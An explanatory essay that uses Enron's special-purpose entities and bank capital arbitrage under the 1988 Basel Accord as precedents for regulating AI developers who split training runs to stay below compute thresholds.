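# Off-balance-sheet structuring and bank capital arbitrage as precedents for regulating split AI training runs

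## Why rules with thresholds invite firms to divide an activity

Off-balance-sheet structuring means putting assets and debts into a legally separate entity to keep them out of the accounts of the firm behind it. In regulatory capital arbitrage, a similar practice in banking, a bank lowers the amount of shareholders' money that regulators require of it while bearing nearly the same risk as before. Both practices redraw the boundary of what a rule applies to. Enron, the US energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, hid debt in partnerships. In the years before the 2007–08 financial crisis, banks moved loans into separate entities and often kept the risk of loss.

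Some AI laws now work similarly, placing duties on a model's developer only if training took more than a set amount of computing. In a split training run, a developer divides the training of one model among phases, companies or sites. The duties may then depend on whether the parts count as one run or several. Accountants and bank supervisors have struggled with that kind of question for decades, and several of their answers failed.

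### Accounts, special-purpose entities and capital

A balance sheet lists what a firm owns and how much of it was funded by debt and by shareholders' money (equity). If a lender has $10 billion of car loans, funded by $9 billion of debt and $1 billion of equity, anyone who reads its balance sheet can see that it has borrowed nine dollars for every dollar its shareholders put in.

The lender could instead hold some of those loans through a special-purpose entity, which can be a company, trust or partnership. The *Report on Special Purpose Entities* (2009) by the Joint Forum, a group of international banking, securities and insurance supervisors, describes an entity that a sponsoring firm (the sponsor) creates, usually just to acquire and finance particular assets or liabilities. Bankers often call it a vehicle. Kavanagh's *The Uses and Abuses of Structured Finance* (2003) gives the example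 of GMAC, the lending arm of General Motors. GMAC could borrow against its car loans in its own name, which kept both the loans and the debt in its accounts. Or it could sell the loans to a trust, which paid for them by issuing securities to investors, who then collected the car buyers' monthly payments. Moving loans into an entity that funds itself this way is called securitization.

Suppose the lender with $10 billion of loans sells $4 billion of them to such a trust and uses the cash to repay debt. Its balance sheet now shows $6 billion of loans, $5 billion of debt and $1 billion of equity, so it has five dollars of borrowing per dollar of equity instead of nine. The car buyers are as likely to miss payments as before. The lender is safer if the trust's investors will bear the losses, but if it has promised to cover those losses itself, its ratio has improved while its risk is unchanged.

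The accounting remedy is consolidation, in which one firm reports another entity's assets and debts as part of its own accounts. If the lender consolidated the trust, the $4 billion would return to both sides of its balance sheet and the ratio would go back to nine to one. A sponsor cannot avoid consolidation just by forming a separate company. Kavanagh explains that the sponsor must also lack control over the entity, and that the entity must actually have taken on the risks and rewards of the assets.

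What a bank includes in its accounts also affects its capital requirement, the minimum amount of shareholders' money and similar funds it must have to absorb losses on its assets. At a requirement of 8 per cent, a bank with $100 million of loans needs $8 million of capital, or $4 million if half the loans are not counted.

### Training compute and compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It differs from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

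A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. In the best-known example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Roughly 53,000 A100s running at full capacity would take a week to perform that much computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's research service, lists the developer's duties: notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its wider risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).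 A developer just above the threshold would therefore benefit from being just below it.

Although Heim and Koessler do not think compute measures danger well, they defend it as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider, such as a cloud provider, can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Those are the usual merits of a bright-line test, a rule that depends on one fixed number. The alternative is a substance test, which depends on who in fact controls an activity, bears its risk or gains from it. It is harder to evade but also harder to apply, since two honest examiners may disagree about who controls what.

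### The unit, its edge and the benefit of the whole

Suppose a rule applies to any project larger than 100, and a firm wants to carry out a project of 130. If the firm divides the project into parts of 60, 40 and 30, and the regulator assesses each part separately, the rule never applies. Adding any two parts does not change this, because the largest pair totals exactly 100. The regulator must find all three parts and have grounds for adding them together. An aggregation rule specifies which parts to add before comparing the total with the threshold, and consolidation serves much the same purpose in accounting.

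A firm gains from dividing an activity only if the rule applies to some unit, the firm can influence where that unit ends, and the firm still gets the benefit of the whole activity after dividing it.

Financial firms can easily change the units that a rule counts, since anyone can form a company for a modest fee, and a bank can sell a loan, guarantee it, or bundle it with a thousand others. The boundaries of an AI model are also unclear. Erben and colleagues point out that developers now update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified old one, and that the phases of training have begun to merge. Developers first put a model through pre-training, one very large run on general data, and then through several kinds of further training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, partly because the fine-tuning that followed usually took about 1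 per cent as much compute, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. At those proportions, hardly any developer could hide much compute in the later phases. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, that pattern has been breaking down, and developers rely heavily on methods that regulators often leave out of the count, such as generating artificial training data or training one model on the outputs of another. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing regimes and found none that attaches a duty to inference, the computing that a finished model uses when it answers.

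Dividing an activity differs from doing less of it because the firm keeps the benefit of the whole. If three unrelated laboratories train separate models with 60, 40 and 30 units of compute, none has evaded the rule, because none has a model trained with 130. Heim and Koessler call training compute hard to circumvent because a developer who uses less of it generally gets a weaker model, which poses less risk. Their argument is sound for a developer who cuts compute, but it does not cover one who divides it between successive phases. If the 40-unit phase starts from the model that the 60-unit phase produced, and the 30-unit phase starts from the result, the final model has been trained with all 130 units.

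The parts can also run side by side. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how developers train several copies of a model at once, each on its own share of the data, and regularly merge what the copies have learned. This used to require very fast connections within one building. Newer methods cut the traffic between copies, often by a factor of up to 500, and the team that trained INTELLECT-1 over the ordinary internet had to synchronise its machines only once every 38 minutes. The counterpart in finance is a lender that sells its car loans but keeps earning from them and covering their losses.

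A capital requirement fits this pattern, except that it grows in proportion to the loans. A bank that spreads 130 of loans over three of its own departments therefore needs as much capital as before. It gains only if some of the loans move to an entity that the supervisor does not treat as part of the bank. The size of each part then matters much less than whether it counts as part of the bank, which may be decided by a bright-line or a substance test.

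The incentive to avoid a rule also persists as more firms act on it. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, imagines a financial institution that holds a $100 share for $101, including an extra capital cost of 1 per cent, when it could hold a derivative with the same gains and losses for $100.50. In ordinary markets, traders close a price gap by exploiting it, but this gap lasts until somebody changes the rule that creates it.

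### Breaking the rule, defeating it, or missing it by accident

The same division into 60, 40 and 30 can be three different things, depending on how the rule is worded and why the firm divided the work.

Suppose the law tells developers to add up everything that went into a model, and a developer trains one model with 130 but reports three unrelated projects. That developer has broken the rule as written, but the regulator lacks the information to detect it. Kryś and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which someone spreads a training run over several cloud providers to avoid oversight. They think this would be difficult to detect unless the providers shared what they knew, because no single provider would see the whole run. Kavanagh puts several of Enron's entities in the same category, since they did not meet the conditions for staying out of Enron's accounts.

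Suppose the law regulates training "by one company", and a developer forms three companies and passes the model from one to the next. The developer has followed the wording of the law but defeated its purpose, which McBarnet (2006), in *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?*, calls creative compliance. Her later paper, *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (2010), draws on some 25 years of interviews with bankers, lawyers, accountants and regulators. When lawmakers required companies to consolidate their subsidiaries, she reports, advisers designed "non-subsidiary subsidiaries", entities that did a subsidiary's job but fell just outside the legal definition. When tax authorities moved against investors who sold shares and promptly bought them back to claim a loss, investors changed the details of the trades and continued. She found that clear definitions and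 thresholds were especially useful to lawyers designing ways around a rule, which complicates the case for choosing a bright-line test because it is clear. The interviews show how practitioners thought about rules, but not what share of all deals had evasion as their main aim.

Partnoy thinks scholars should stop simply calling such deals perfectly legal and should ask, among other things, whether the people involved reasonably believed that their transaction deserved the lighter treatment. McBarnet's interviews support him to some extent. The lawyers worried most that the authorities might challenge the structure, and people who are confident in their legal position do not usually worry about that.

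A firm may also divide an activity for reasons unrelated to the rule. The largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts, about the demand of 80,000 households, and few places can supply that much to one new customer. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Under a law that counted compute site by site, runs like these could fall below the threshold even if nobody had planned it. Finance has many similar cases, and Kavanagh describes two. A trust that holds only car loans lets a pension fund invest in car buyers' payments without exposure to steel prices and labour disputes at General Motors. A reinsurer keeps the first $150 million of possible hurricane claims and uses a special-purpose entity to pass the next $100 million to investors.

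Writers disagree about how much off-balance-sheet finance fits each description. Kavanagh, a risk consultant who wrote soon after Enron's collapse, held that Enron's entities had almost nothing in common with ordinary ones, and likened new restrictions to shooting the messenger. McBarnet considers many of Enron's devices standard practice. She recounts a 2002 meeting of the US bond dealers' association at which a member asked Harvey Pitt, then the chief US securities regulator, how the market was supposed to tell the members' deals from Enron's, and Pitt had no ready answer.

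The Joint Forum, which regards special-purpose entities as "not inherently problematic", lists among sponsors' motives the transfer of risk, cheaper funding, better-looking accounts and lower capital requirements. A sponsor can have all of these motives for a single deal. Off-balance-sheet finance has included outright breaches of the rules, creative compliance and innocent accidents, and an examiner who has only the legal documents may not be able to tell them apart.

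A regulator has to decide when to count the parts of a divided activity as one. If it combines too few, a firm can split an activity of 130 into parts of 60, 40 and 30 that each fall below the threshold, and the rule binds only firms that did not divide their activity. If it combines too many, a bank that has truly sold its loans would need capital against losses that others will bear, and a university that makes a small change to a public model would be held responsible for all the compute someone else used to build it.

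## Enron's partnerships and the 3 per cent equity test

In the 1990s, US accountants had an unusually exact rule for deciding when a company must consolidate a special-purpose entity, or treat it as part of itself. They presumed that the sponsor would consolidate the entity unless an independent owner met two conditions. The owner had to invest equity of at least 3 per cent of the entity's assets and keep that money at risk throughout the arrangement, which was largely a bright-line test. The same owner also had to control the entity, which was judged on substance.

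Enron kept more than half a billion dollars of debt out of every year-end balance sheet from 1997 to 2000 by using an entity called Chewco, which did not meet the 3 per cent equity condition. It then set up other entities that seemed to meet the condition but took on hardly any of Enron's risk. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, usually known as the Powers Report, reconstructed both kinds from some 430,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 65 people. Enron's board had set up the inquiry in October 2001. The investigators could not compel anyone to talk, and the main organisers of the partnerships and the auditor, Arthur Andersen, refused to answer most questions.

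The 3 per cent figure came from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They regarded it as the minimum, and held that the right level depended on the circumstances. The equity had to be at risk, so money did not count if somebody had guaranteed it or promised the investor a return. If payments to the investor took the equity below the minimum, the investor had to put more in.

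Even so, the test was lenient. An entity with $100 million of assets needed only $3 million from an outsider. It could borrow the other $97 million, and the sponsor could guarantee the loans.

Enron had strong reasons to use that freedom. In the late 1990s it was buying power plants, pipelines and other businesses that would take years to produce much cash. More debt would have endangered its credit rating, on which its energy trading depended, and issuing new shares would have reduced its earnings per share. Enron could avoid both problems by having a separate entity borrow in its own name.

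### Chewco's borrowed equity

In 1993 Enron formed an investment partnership called JEDI with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Enron contributed $250 million of its own stock and CalPERS contributed $250 million in cash. Because the two controlled JEDI jointly, Enron reported its share of JEDI's profits and losses but left JEDI's debt off its balance sheet.

By 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS, its partner in JEDI, to join a larger partnership, but believed the fund would not invest in both. They agreed that CalPERS would give up its stake in JEDI for $383 million. Without a new partner, Enron would have had to consolidate JEDI into its accounts. Andrew Fastow, the head of Enron's finance group, proposed to manage and invest in the replacement, Chewco. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow and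 was too junior for the disclosure requirement to apply, took his place.

Chewco bought the stake in November 1997 entirely with bank loans, which Enron guaranteed. The employees involved knew that this failed the test and meant to repair it by the end of the year. They approached outside investors and found none. In December they replaced the loans with three sources of money:

- a $240 million loan from Barclays Bank, guaranteed by Enron
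- a $132 million advance from JEDI itself
- $11.5 million described as equity.

These add up to $383.5 million, which matches the price. Three per cent of $383 million is $11.49 million, so Chewco's organisers had aimed almost exactly at the minimum.

Kopper supplied only about $125,000 of the equity. The other $11.4 million came from Barclays, which lent it to two shell companies that then invested in Chewco. In the documents, the loans were "certificates" and the interest was "yield", so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. According to Powers and colleagues, this arrangement was not unusual in the financing of special-purpose entities at the time.

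Barclays also required the shell companies to deposit $6.6 million, on the day the deal closed, in reserve accounts pledged to the bank as security. The money came from $16.6 million that JEDI had paid Chewco out of the proceeds of a recent investment sale. Cash from JEDI, the partnership Chewco was buying into, thus protected more than half of the supposed outside equity.

How far Chewco fell short depends on what one is willing to count:

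| What counts as outside equity at risk | Amount | Share of $383.5 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything labelled equity | $11.5 million | 3.0% |
| Barclays' money alone, because Kopper worked for Enron | $11.4 million | just under 3% |
| Barclays' money, less the cash pledged to the bank | $4.8 million | 1.3% |
| Nothing from Barclays, because it had made loans | $0 | 0% |

Pledged cash covered $6.6 million of Barclays' money. Barclays could not lose that part, so it did not count as equity, and Chewco was at least that far short of the 3 per cent it needed. Powers and colleagues therefore did not need to decide whether a loan could ever count as equity.

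That small gap had a large effect because the accounting for JEDI depended on the accounting for Chewco. Enron could leave JEDI out of its accounts only while it shared control with an independent partner. If Chewco belonged in Enron's accounts, Enron was on both sides of the partnership and had to consolidate JEDI too. Correcting the error added $711 million to Enron's reported debt for 1997, or about $108 for every dollar of missing equity.

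It was less clear whether Chewco met the control condition. Kopper ran its general partner, the partner that normally manages a partnership. In December 1997 the parties put modest limits on his powers, and he transferred his interest in the limited partner to William Dodson, later known among Enron's finance staff as his domestic partner. Those changes may have been enough to show that Kopper did not control Chewco. Even if he did, he was perhaps too junior for his control to count as Enron's. A long investigation could not resolve the question of control, although anyone with the bank documents could apply the equity condition in an afternoon.

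In February 2002 Powers and colleagues still did not know why Enron had accepted a structure that so plainly failed the 3 per cent test, when it had good reason to find a real investor for so small a sum. They could not tell whether its staff had been careless or had put their own interests first. Kopper did profit from the structure, because Enron's buyout of Chewco in March 2001 turned his and Dodson's $125,000 into about $10.5 million, not counting management fees.

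### Hedges backed by Enron's own shares

Fastow's later partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, affected Enron's profits more than its debt. Enron used them to create hedges. In an ordinary hedge, a company pays a financially sound outsider to bear the loss if an investment falls in value.

Enron first tried its own version on shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider. It had bought them for $10 million in 1998, and by May 1999, after Rhythms went public, they were worth about $300 million. An agreement barred Enron from selling them before the end of the year. Enron revalued the shares every quarter, so a fall in their price would reduce its reported profit. Hedging such a large position with an outside firm would have been prohibitively expensive, if possible at all.

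Fastow, by then chief financial officer, formed LJM1 with $1 million of his own and $15 million from two outside investors. Enron gave LJM1 Enron shares worth $276 million at market prices, and LJM1 gave Enron a $64 million promissory note. LJM1 then put 1.6 million of the shares and $3.75 million in cash into a subsidiary called Swap Sub. In return, Swap Sub gave Enron a put option, the right to sell Swap Sub the Rhythms shares for $56 each in June 2004. If those shares became worthless, Swap Sub would owe about $302 million, but it had little except Enron stock to pay with.

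Swap Sub was insolvent on the day it began. It owed about $104 million under the option, and its assets were the $3.75 million in cash and Enron shares valued at $80 million, which left it about $20 million short. The shares were valued at a discount because Swap Sub could not sell them for four years. At their full market price of about $81 each, they would have been worth $130 million, and Swap Sub would have appeared to have about $30 million of equity. Andersen later admitted that it had wrongly passed the entity. Powers and colleagues found that some calculations in Andersen's working papers used the undiscounted price, which may have been the mistake.

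In 2000 Enron repeated the idea with four much larger entities, the Raptors, using LJM2 as the outside investor. LJM2 put $30 million into Raptor I. Enron mainly contributed its own stock and contracts to receive more of it, worth about $537 million at market prices. Raptor I agreed not to sell the stock for three years, so Enron valued it at $187 million below market value. Enron reckoned that Raptor I could absorb losses equal to that discount plus LJM2's investment, or $217 million.

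Raptor I then signed contracts to pay Enron for any fall in the value of certain Enron investments and to receive any rise. When an investment lost $10 million, Enron recorded the loss and also a $10 million gain from Raptor I, so its reported profit did not change.

LJM2 bore almost none of the risk. Under an unwritten understanding, Raptor I could not begin hedging until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. Enron therefore paid Raptor I $41 million for a put option on Enron's own stock, in effect betting that its share price would fall, and Raptor I passed the money on to LJM2. The accountants treated the payment as profit, so on paper LJM2 still had $30 million invested. Fastow told LJM2's investors that the partnership had "already received its return of and on capital".

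The design was weak because the entity's ability to cover Enron's losses depended on Enron's stock price. Suppose an entity has $200 million of Enron stock and promises to cover losses on Enron's investments. If the investments lose $150 million, the entity can pay, unless Enron's stock has halved and left it with only $100 million. Even when it can pay, it does so with value that Enron supplied. Powers and colleagues concluded that Enron was hedging with itself.

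Raptor III was weaker still. Enron used it to hedge its interest in New Power, an electricity retailer it had created, and funded it with New Power's own shares. Raptor III had about 24 million of them and promised to compensate Enron if 18 million similar shares fell below $21. At $10 a share, Raptor III's shares would be worth $240 million, but it would owe Enron $198 million on the hedge and another $259 million on a promissory note. Enron excluded the note when it calculated whether Raptor III could pay. New Power's shares fell below $10 within about six weeks of the hedge.

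Enron's own stock fell too, from $68 when Enron bought the put option from Raptor I to $55 in March 2001 and $27 that September. To protect Raptor I, Enron had already promised to make up the difference if its stock fell below $81, so Enron was insuring its own insurer. In December 2000 it let the weaker Raptors draw on the stronger ones for 45 days. By late March 2001 the shortfall had reached $504 million. Enron transferred more than $800 million of contracts for its own stock to the Raptors and reported a loss of only $36.6 million. It closed the Raptors in September, when they owed $3.2 billion and had assets of $2.5 billion.

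### The earnings and debt that Enron had to correct

Enron reported $650 million in profit before tax for the last two quarters of 2000, and the Raptors supplied $532 million of it, more than 80 per cent. In the fourth quarter Enron reported a profit of $286 million, but without the Raptors it would have reported a loss of $176 million. Over the five quarters to September 2001, profit before tax would have been $429 million without the Raptors instead of $1.5 billion, leaving out the cost of closing them.

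On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a $544 million after-tax charge against earnings ($710 million before tax), mainly reflecting the gap between the Raptors' debts and their assets. This was about half of the $1.01 billion in one-off charges Enron took that quarter, when it made an overall loss of $618 million.

The same day, Enron disclosed that shareholders' equity would fall by $1.2 billion. About $1 billion of that corrected an accounting error. Enron had given the Raptors stock and stock contracts in exchange for promissory notes, and had recorded the notes as an asset and an increase in equity. A company that issues stock for a promissory note has not yet received any money, so Enron's equity should not have risen. The other $200 million came from closing the Raptors.

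Chewco and Swap Sub came to light in a separate correction three weeks later. In Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001), a notice to investors dated 8 November, the company announced that it should have consolidated Chewco, JEDI and Swap Sub. The effects, in millions of dollars, were:

| Year | Net income first reported | Change | Year-end equity first reported | Change | Year-end debt first reported | Change |
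|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1997 | 105 | −45 | 5,618 | −262 | 6,254 | +711 |
| 1998 | 703 | −107 | 7,048 | −391 | 7,357 | +561 |
| 1999 | 893 | −248 | 9,570 | −706 | 8,152 | +685 |
| 2000 | 979 | −99 | 11,470 | −750 | 10,229 | +628 |

The debt figures are year-end balances. Much of the borrowing may appear in several rows, so adding the rows together would overstate the total. Powers and colleagues give somewhat different income reductions for the first two years, $28 million and $133 million, and their equity figures differ by a few million dollars.

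Enron also made corrections that its auditors had proposed in earlier years but that were left out at the time as immaterial. For 1997 these came to $51 million, nearly half of that year's reported net income. Including these corrections, the restatement reduced income by $96 million for 1997, $113 million for 1998, $250 million for 1999 and $132 million for 2000, according to Enron (2001). Income for 1997 fell from $105 million to $9 million. From 1997 to the third quarter of 2001, the restatement removed $586 million, or about 20 per cent of net income, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Reissues Financial Reports*. The newspaper also reported that the partnerships had protected Enron's credit rating and so helped it borrow cheaply.

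The restatement did not consolidate the Raptors. After the $710 million charge, Enron's books still showed a net gain of $367 million from its dealings with them. Powers and colleagues thought it might have been more appropriate to reverse all of the nearly $1.1 billion in recorded profit. Enron therefore corrected its accounts more thoroughly for the entities that had failed the equity test than for those that had done most to inflate its recent profits.

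### What the auditor, the board and the disclosures missed

Andersen knew in 1997 that a large bank had provided $11.4 million of Chewco's equity, and accepted the arrangement. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that the firm had not known about the cash pledged to the bank. That cash came from JEDI's $16.6 million payment to Chewco. Andersen had traced the payment, but the investigators could not establish whether its staff saw, or should have seen, where the money went next.

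Ignorance is a much weaker defence for Andersen in the case of the Raptors. Its accountants helped to design them, advised on them until they closed and charged about $1.3 million for the work. In February 2001 Andersen partners met to discuss serious concerns about Enron's dealings with Fastow's partnerships. A week later, two of them attended a board audit committee meeting, and there is no evidence that they raised the concerns. One of the two reported that the audit had found no material weaknesses.

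The board had less information. There is no evidence that any director other than Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, knew of Kopper's role in Chewco. Management did not bring Raptor III or the March 2001 rescue to the board. Fastow told the board's finance committee that LJM2's projected return was about 18 per cent a year, and five months later told LJM2's investors to expect 51 per cent.

The directors had nevertheless approved Fastow's position on both sides of these deals, and they had been given a strong hint about Raptor I. Notes apparently taken at the finance committee's May 2000 meeting describe a structure that "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility" (swings in profit and loss). A chart shown to the committee listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first risk. The directors relied on assurances that Andersen was comfortable with the plan. Their annual reviews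 of the partnership deals reportedly lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and nobody asked Fastow until October 2001 how much he had earned, which was more than $30 million. Winokur had been a director throughout, so only Powers and Troubh made the report's criticisms of the board.

Enron's public filings mentioned LJM1, LJM2 and the Raptors, and a careful reader of the 2000 annual report could have learned that hedges with the Raptors had produced about $500 million of revenue. But the filings left out the facts that would have explained the deals. Enron wrote that it had bought "share-settled options" on its own stock, but did not say that these options would pay off if the stock fell. It disclosed sales to the partnerships but not that it had bought some of the assets back. It also assured investors that the terms were comparable to those an unrelated party would have accepted, though the investigators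 found no sign that anyone had checked. Even with access to Enron's files, the investigators could not work out which deals some of the notes described.

In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), Representative Richard Burr complained that the investigators had found more in three months than the auditors had in four years. The contrast is even sharper for Chewco. The letter that set aside the $6.6 million was signed by an Enron officer and dated 30 December 1997. Nearly four years later, in late October 2001, directors asked for a briefing after press reports, and Enron's accountants and lawyers went back to the 1997 documents. Enron announced the restatement on 8 November.

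### Failing the test and lacking substance

At the same hearing the committee's chairman, Billy Tauzin, called Enron an aberration and argued that none of it would have happened had the company followed the accounting rules. But the rules allowed a similar arrangement. If a real investor had put $11.5 million into Chewco, left it at risk and taken control, Enron could properly have kept JEDI's debt off its balance sheet while still guaranteeing Chewco's $240 million loan. Its shareholders would have been exposed to nearly the same losses and would have learned no more about the debt from the accounts.

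The Raptors had a different defect. LJM2's $30 million would have been 3 per cent of the assets of a $1 billion entity, and Andersen required Enron to repeat the calculation with each new hedge. The calculation did not test whether the hedge transferred any risk. Powers and colleagues doubted that the equity was still at risk once LJM2 had received its $41 million, and on that view the Raptors failed the equity condition as well. Even the supposedly fixed 3 per cent test therefore required a judgement about whether a payment, whatever its label, had in substance returned the investor's money. Swap Sub had both defects, too little equity and a hedge that rested on Enron stock.

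A higher percentage would have made Chewco harder to finance. It would have constrained the Raptors less, because Enron could have returned a larger investment just as quickly. The 2003 accounting rule that US standard-setters wrote in response relied much less on a fixed percentage.

Enron also used the partnerships to move assets out of its accounts around reporting dates. In late 1999 it sold interests in seven assets to LJM1 and LJM2 and later bought back five of them, some within three months. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when an asset seemed to have lost value. In one case Enron sold LJM1 a 13 per cent stake in a Brazilian power project for $11.3 million. Enron then took the position that it no longer controlled the project, which let it record $65 million of income from a related gas contract. The project ran into serious trouble, yet Enron bought the stake back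 for $14.4 million. One employee recalled that Fastow had spoken of a clear understanding that Enron would buy back the stake if it found no other buyer. Others gave innocent reasons for the repurchase. If there was such an understanding, LJM1's money was never at risk and Enron should have kept the project in its accounts.

None of this makes special-purpose entities improper in general. Enron pointed out in its November filing that many companies use them in the ordinary course of business to raise money or hedge risk. Enron had an interest in saying so, but the Joint Forum and Kavanagh make a similar point, and the investigators saw nothing wrong with selling assets to such an entity if the risks and rewards of ownership really pass to the buyer. The investigators examined only Enron's dealings with entities that its own employees ran, while members of Congress spoke at the House hearing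 of Enron having thousands of special-purpose entities or partnerships. Their report therefore does not show how many of the others had similar faults, or how common such faults were at other companies.

JEDI's history supports the defence. From 1993 to 1997 it had an outside partner that had put in $250 million in cash, half of the original capital, and shared control with Enron, so Enron could leave JEDI's debt off its balance sheet under the ordinary accounting rules for joint ventures. Chewco then took over that partner's stake, but an Enron employee ran Chewco, and it had almost no money of its own at risk.

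## How banks cut their capital requirements under the 1988 Basel Accord

Banks in the 1990s could often cut their capital requirements without breaking any rule, whereas Chewco broke the rule that Enron relied on. Banks could do this because the requirement for nearly the same risk varied widely with its legal form, which the bank could choose.

Bank supervisors from twelve countries agreed on the Basel Accord in July 1988. Its text, the Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), states the aims of making international banks sounder and competition between them fairer. International banks had until the end of 1992 to build up capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. At least half of that capital had to be shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves.

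The Accord seemed to work at first. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review for the same committee, reports that about 100 countries adopted the Accord and that the average capital ratio at major banks in the leading economies rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. The review could not separate the effect of the rule from that of pressure by investors.

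### The 8 per cent requirement and the risk weights

To work out its requirement, a bank multiplied each asset by a risk weight of between 0 and 100 per cent, added up the results and took 8 per cent of the total. A guarantee or a promise to lend is not yet a loan, so the bank first multiplied its amount by a conversion factor, which reflected how likely it was to become one. For $100 of each of the following, the sums came out very differently:

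| Exposure of $100 | Conversion factor | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loan to the government of an OECD (mostly rich) country | – | 0% | $0 |
| Loan to a bank in an OECD country | – | 20% | $1.60 |
| Home mortgage | – | 50% | $4 |
| Loan to a company | – | 100% | $8 |
| Guarantee of a company's debt | 100% | 100% | $8 |
| Promise to lend to a company, lasting over a year | 50% | 100% | $4 |
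| Promise to lend to a company, lasting up to a year | 0% | 100% | $0 |

The weights depended on the type of borrower and contract. A loan to the safest company in the country needed the same $8 as a loan to one close to failure. A bank that shortened a promise to lend from 13 months to 12 no longer needed any capital for it. A loan to a bank outside the OECD needed $8 if it ran for 13 months and $1.60 if it ran for 11. Jackson and colleagues compared lending to countries with equal credit ratings and found that banks lent more at short maturities where doing so reduced their capital requirement. They also report that, under a later amendment, a three-month loan to a top-rated company needed 8 per cent, but if the bank instead bought the company's three-month commercial paper (a tradable IOU) and kept it in its trading account, the charge for that company's credit risk could be 0.25 per cent.

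The committee knew that the weights were crude. It wanted a simple system, and admitted to "broad-brush judgements". It also wanted the requirement to cover all off-balance-sheet business, and it applied the ratio to a whole banking group, including subsidiaries. But a special-purpose entity generally did not count as part of the group. If a bank moved loans to one, the supervisor looked only at any support the bank still gave the entity, so the bank's capital requirement depended heavily on how the rules classified that support.

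### Why banks wanted to hold less

*Industry Practices in Credit Risk Modeling and Internal Capital Allocations* (Jones and Mingo, 1998) describes how large banks made their own estimates of how much capital a loan needed. A bank estimated how likely it was to suffer losses of each size, usually over the next year. It then decided what risk of insolvency it would accept, perhaps 3 in 10,000 if it wanted an AA credit rating, and allocated enough equity to keep the risk that low.

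In *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Greenspan (1998) put these estimates at anywhere from less than 1 per cent to well over 30 per cent for individual corporate loans. The Accord required 8 per cent for all such loans.

Bankers generally consider equity much more expensive than debt. Jackson and colleagues explain that when the rules require more equity than a bank would choose, the bank sees the excess as a kind of tax and looks for ways to serve its customers without paying it. The oldest way is cherry-picking, which needs no special-purpose entity. The bank makes fewer loans to sound companies and more to weaker ones that pay higher interest. Its capital ratio stays the same, although its loans are riskier.

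David Jones, a Federal Reserve economist, described three more elaborate techniques in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). He had also taken part in the review by Jackson and colleagues, which works through the same techniques with full balance sheets.

### Keeping the first losses and selling the rest

Suppose a bank must hold $8 of capital against $100 of loans to sound companies. It sells the loans to a vehicle, which raises $96 from investors and $4 from the bank. The bank's $4 is a first-loss piece, which absorbs every loss on the loans until it is used up. If borrowers fail to repay $3, the bank loses $3, as it would have before the sale. The investors lose money only if losses exceed $4.

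When a bank sold loans but kept some of their risk, supervisors called the retained risk "recourse" and normally required a dollar of capital for each dollar of it. The bank therefore needed $4 of capital instead of $8, although it had passed on only the risk of losses above 4 per cent, which may be very unlikely for good loans. According to Jackson and colleagues, support of less than 4 per cent could be enough to give the investors' securities an investment-grade rating. Such a rating usually meant that investors had taken on very little of the credit risk.

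The capital saving shrank as the retained piece grew, and it disappeared once the piece reached $8, where the charge stopped rising. If investors demanded $10 of protection because the loans were poor, the bank would still need $8 of capital and would save none by selling. Banks therefore had the most reason to sell their best loans.

The $4 charge came from how the United States applied the Accord. The 1988 text gave asset sales with recourse a conversion factor of 100 per cent, which on a plain reading would have left the requirement at $8. In 1994 Congress barred US regulators from requiring more capital against assets sold with recourse than the most the bank could lose under its contract, unless safety called for more. The regulators described this history in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001), the Federal Register notice that revised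 their rules.

Congress was right that $4 of capital fully protects a bank on a piece where it can lose at most $4, but requiring only $4 instead of $8 can leave the bank with too little capital for its other loans. Suppose a bank has $100 of safe loans and $100 of risky loans, and estimates that it needs $3 of capital for the safe loans and $12 for the risky ones, or $15 in all. The Accord requires $8 for each group, or $16, so the extra $5 for the safe loans makes up for the $4 shortfall on the risky ones. The bank then sells the safe loans and keeps a $3 first-loss piece. It now has to hold only $3 for that piece and $8 for the risky loans, or $11 in all, although it still bears nearly all the risk for which it needed $15.

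### Having the vehicle make the loans

In the second technique, remote origination, the vehicle lends directly to the borrowers, so the bank never owns the loans. The bank promises to cover some of the vehicle's losses. Jackson and colleagues judge that the bank bears much the same risk as if it had made the loans, sold them and kept a first-loss piece.

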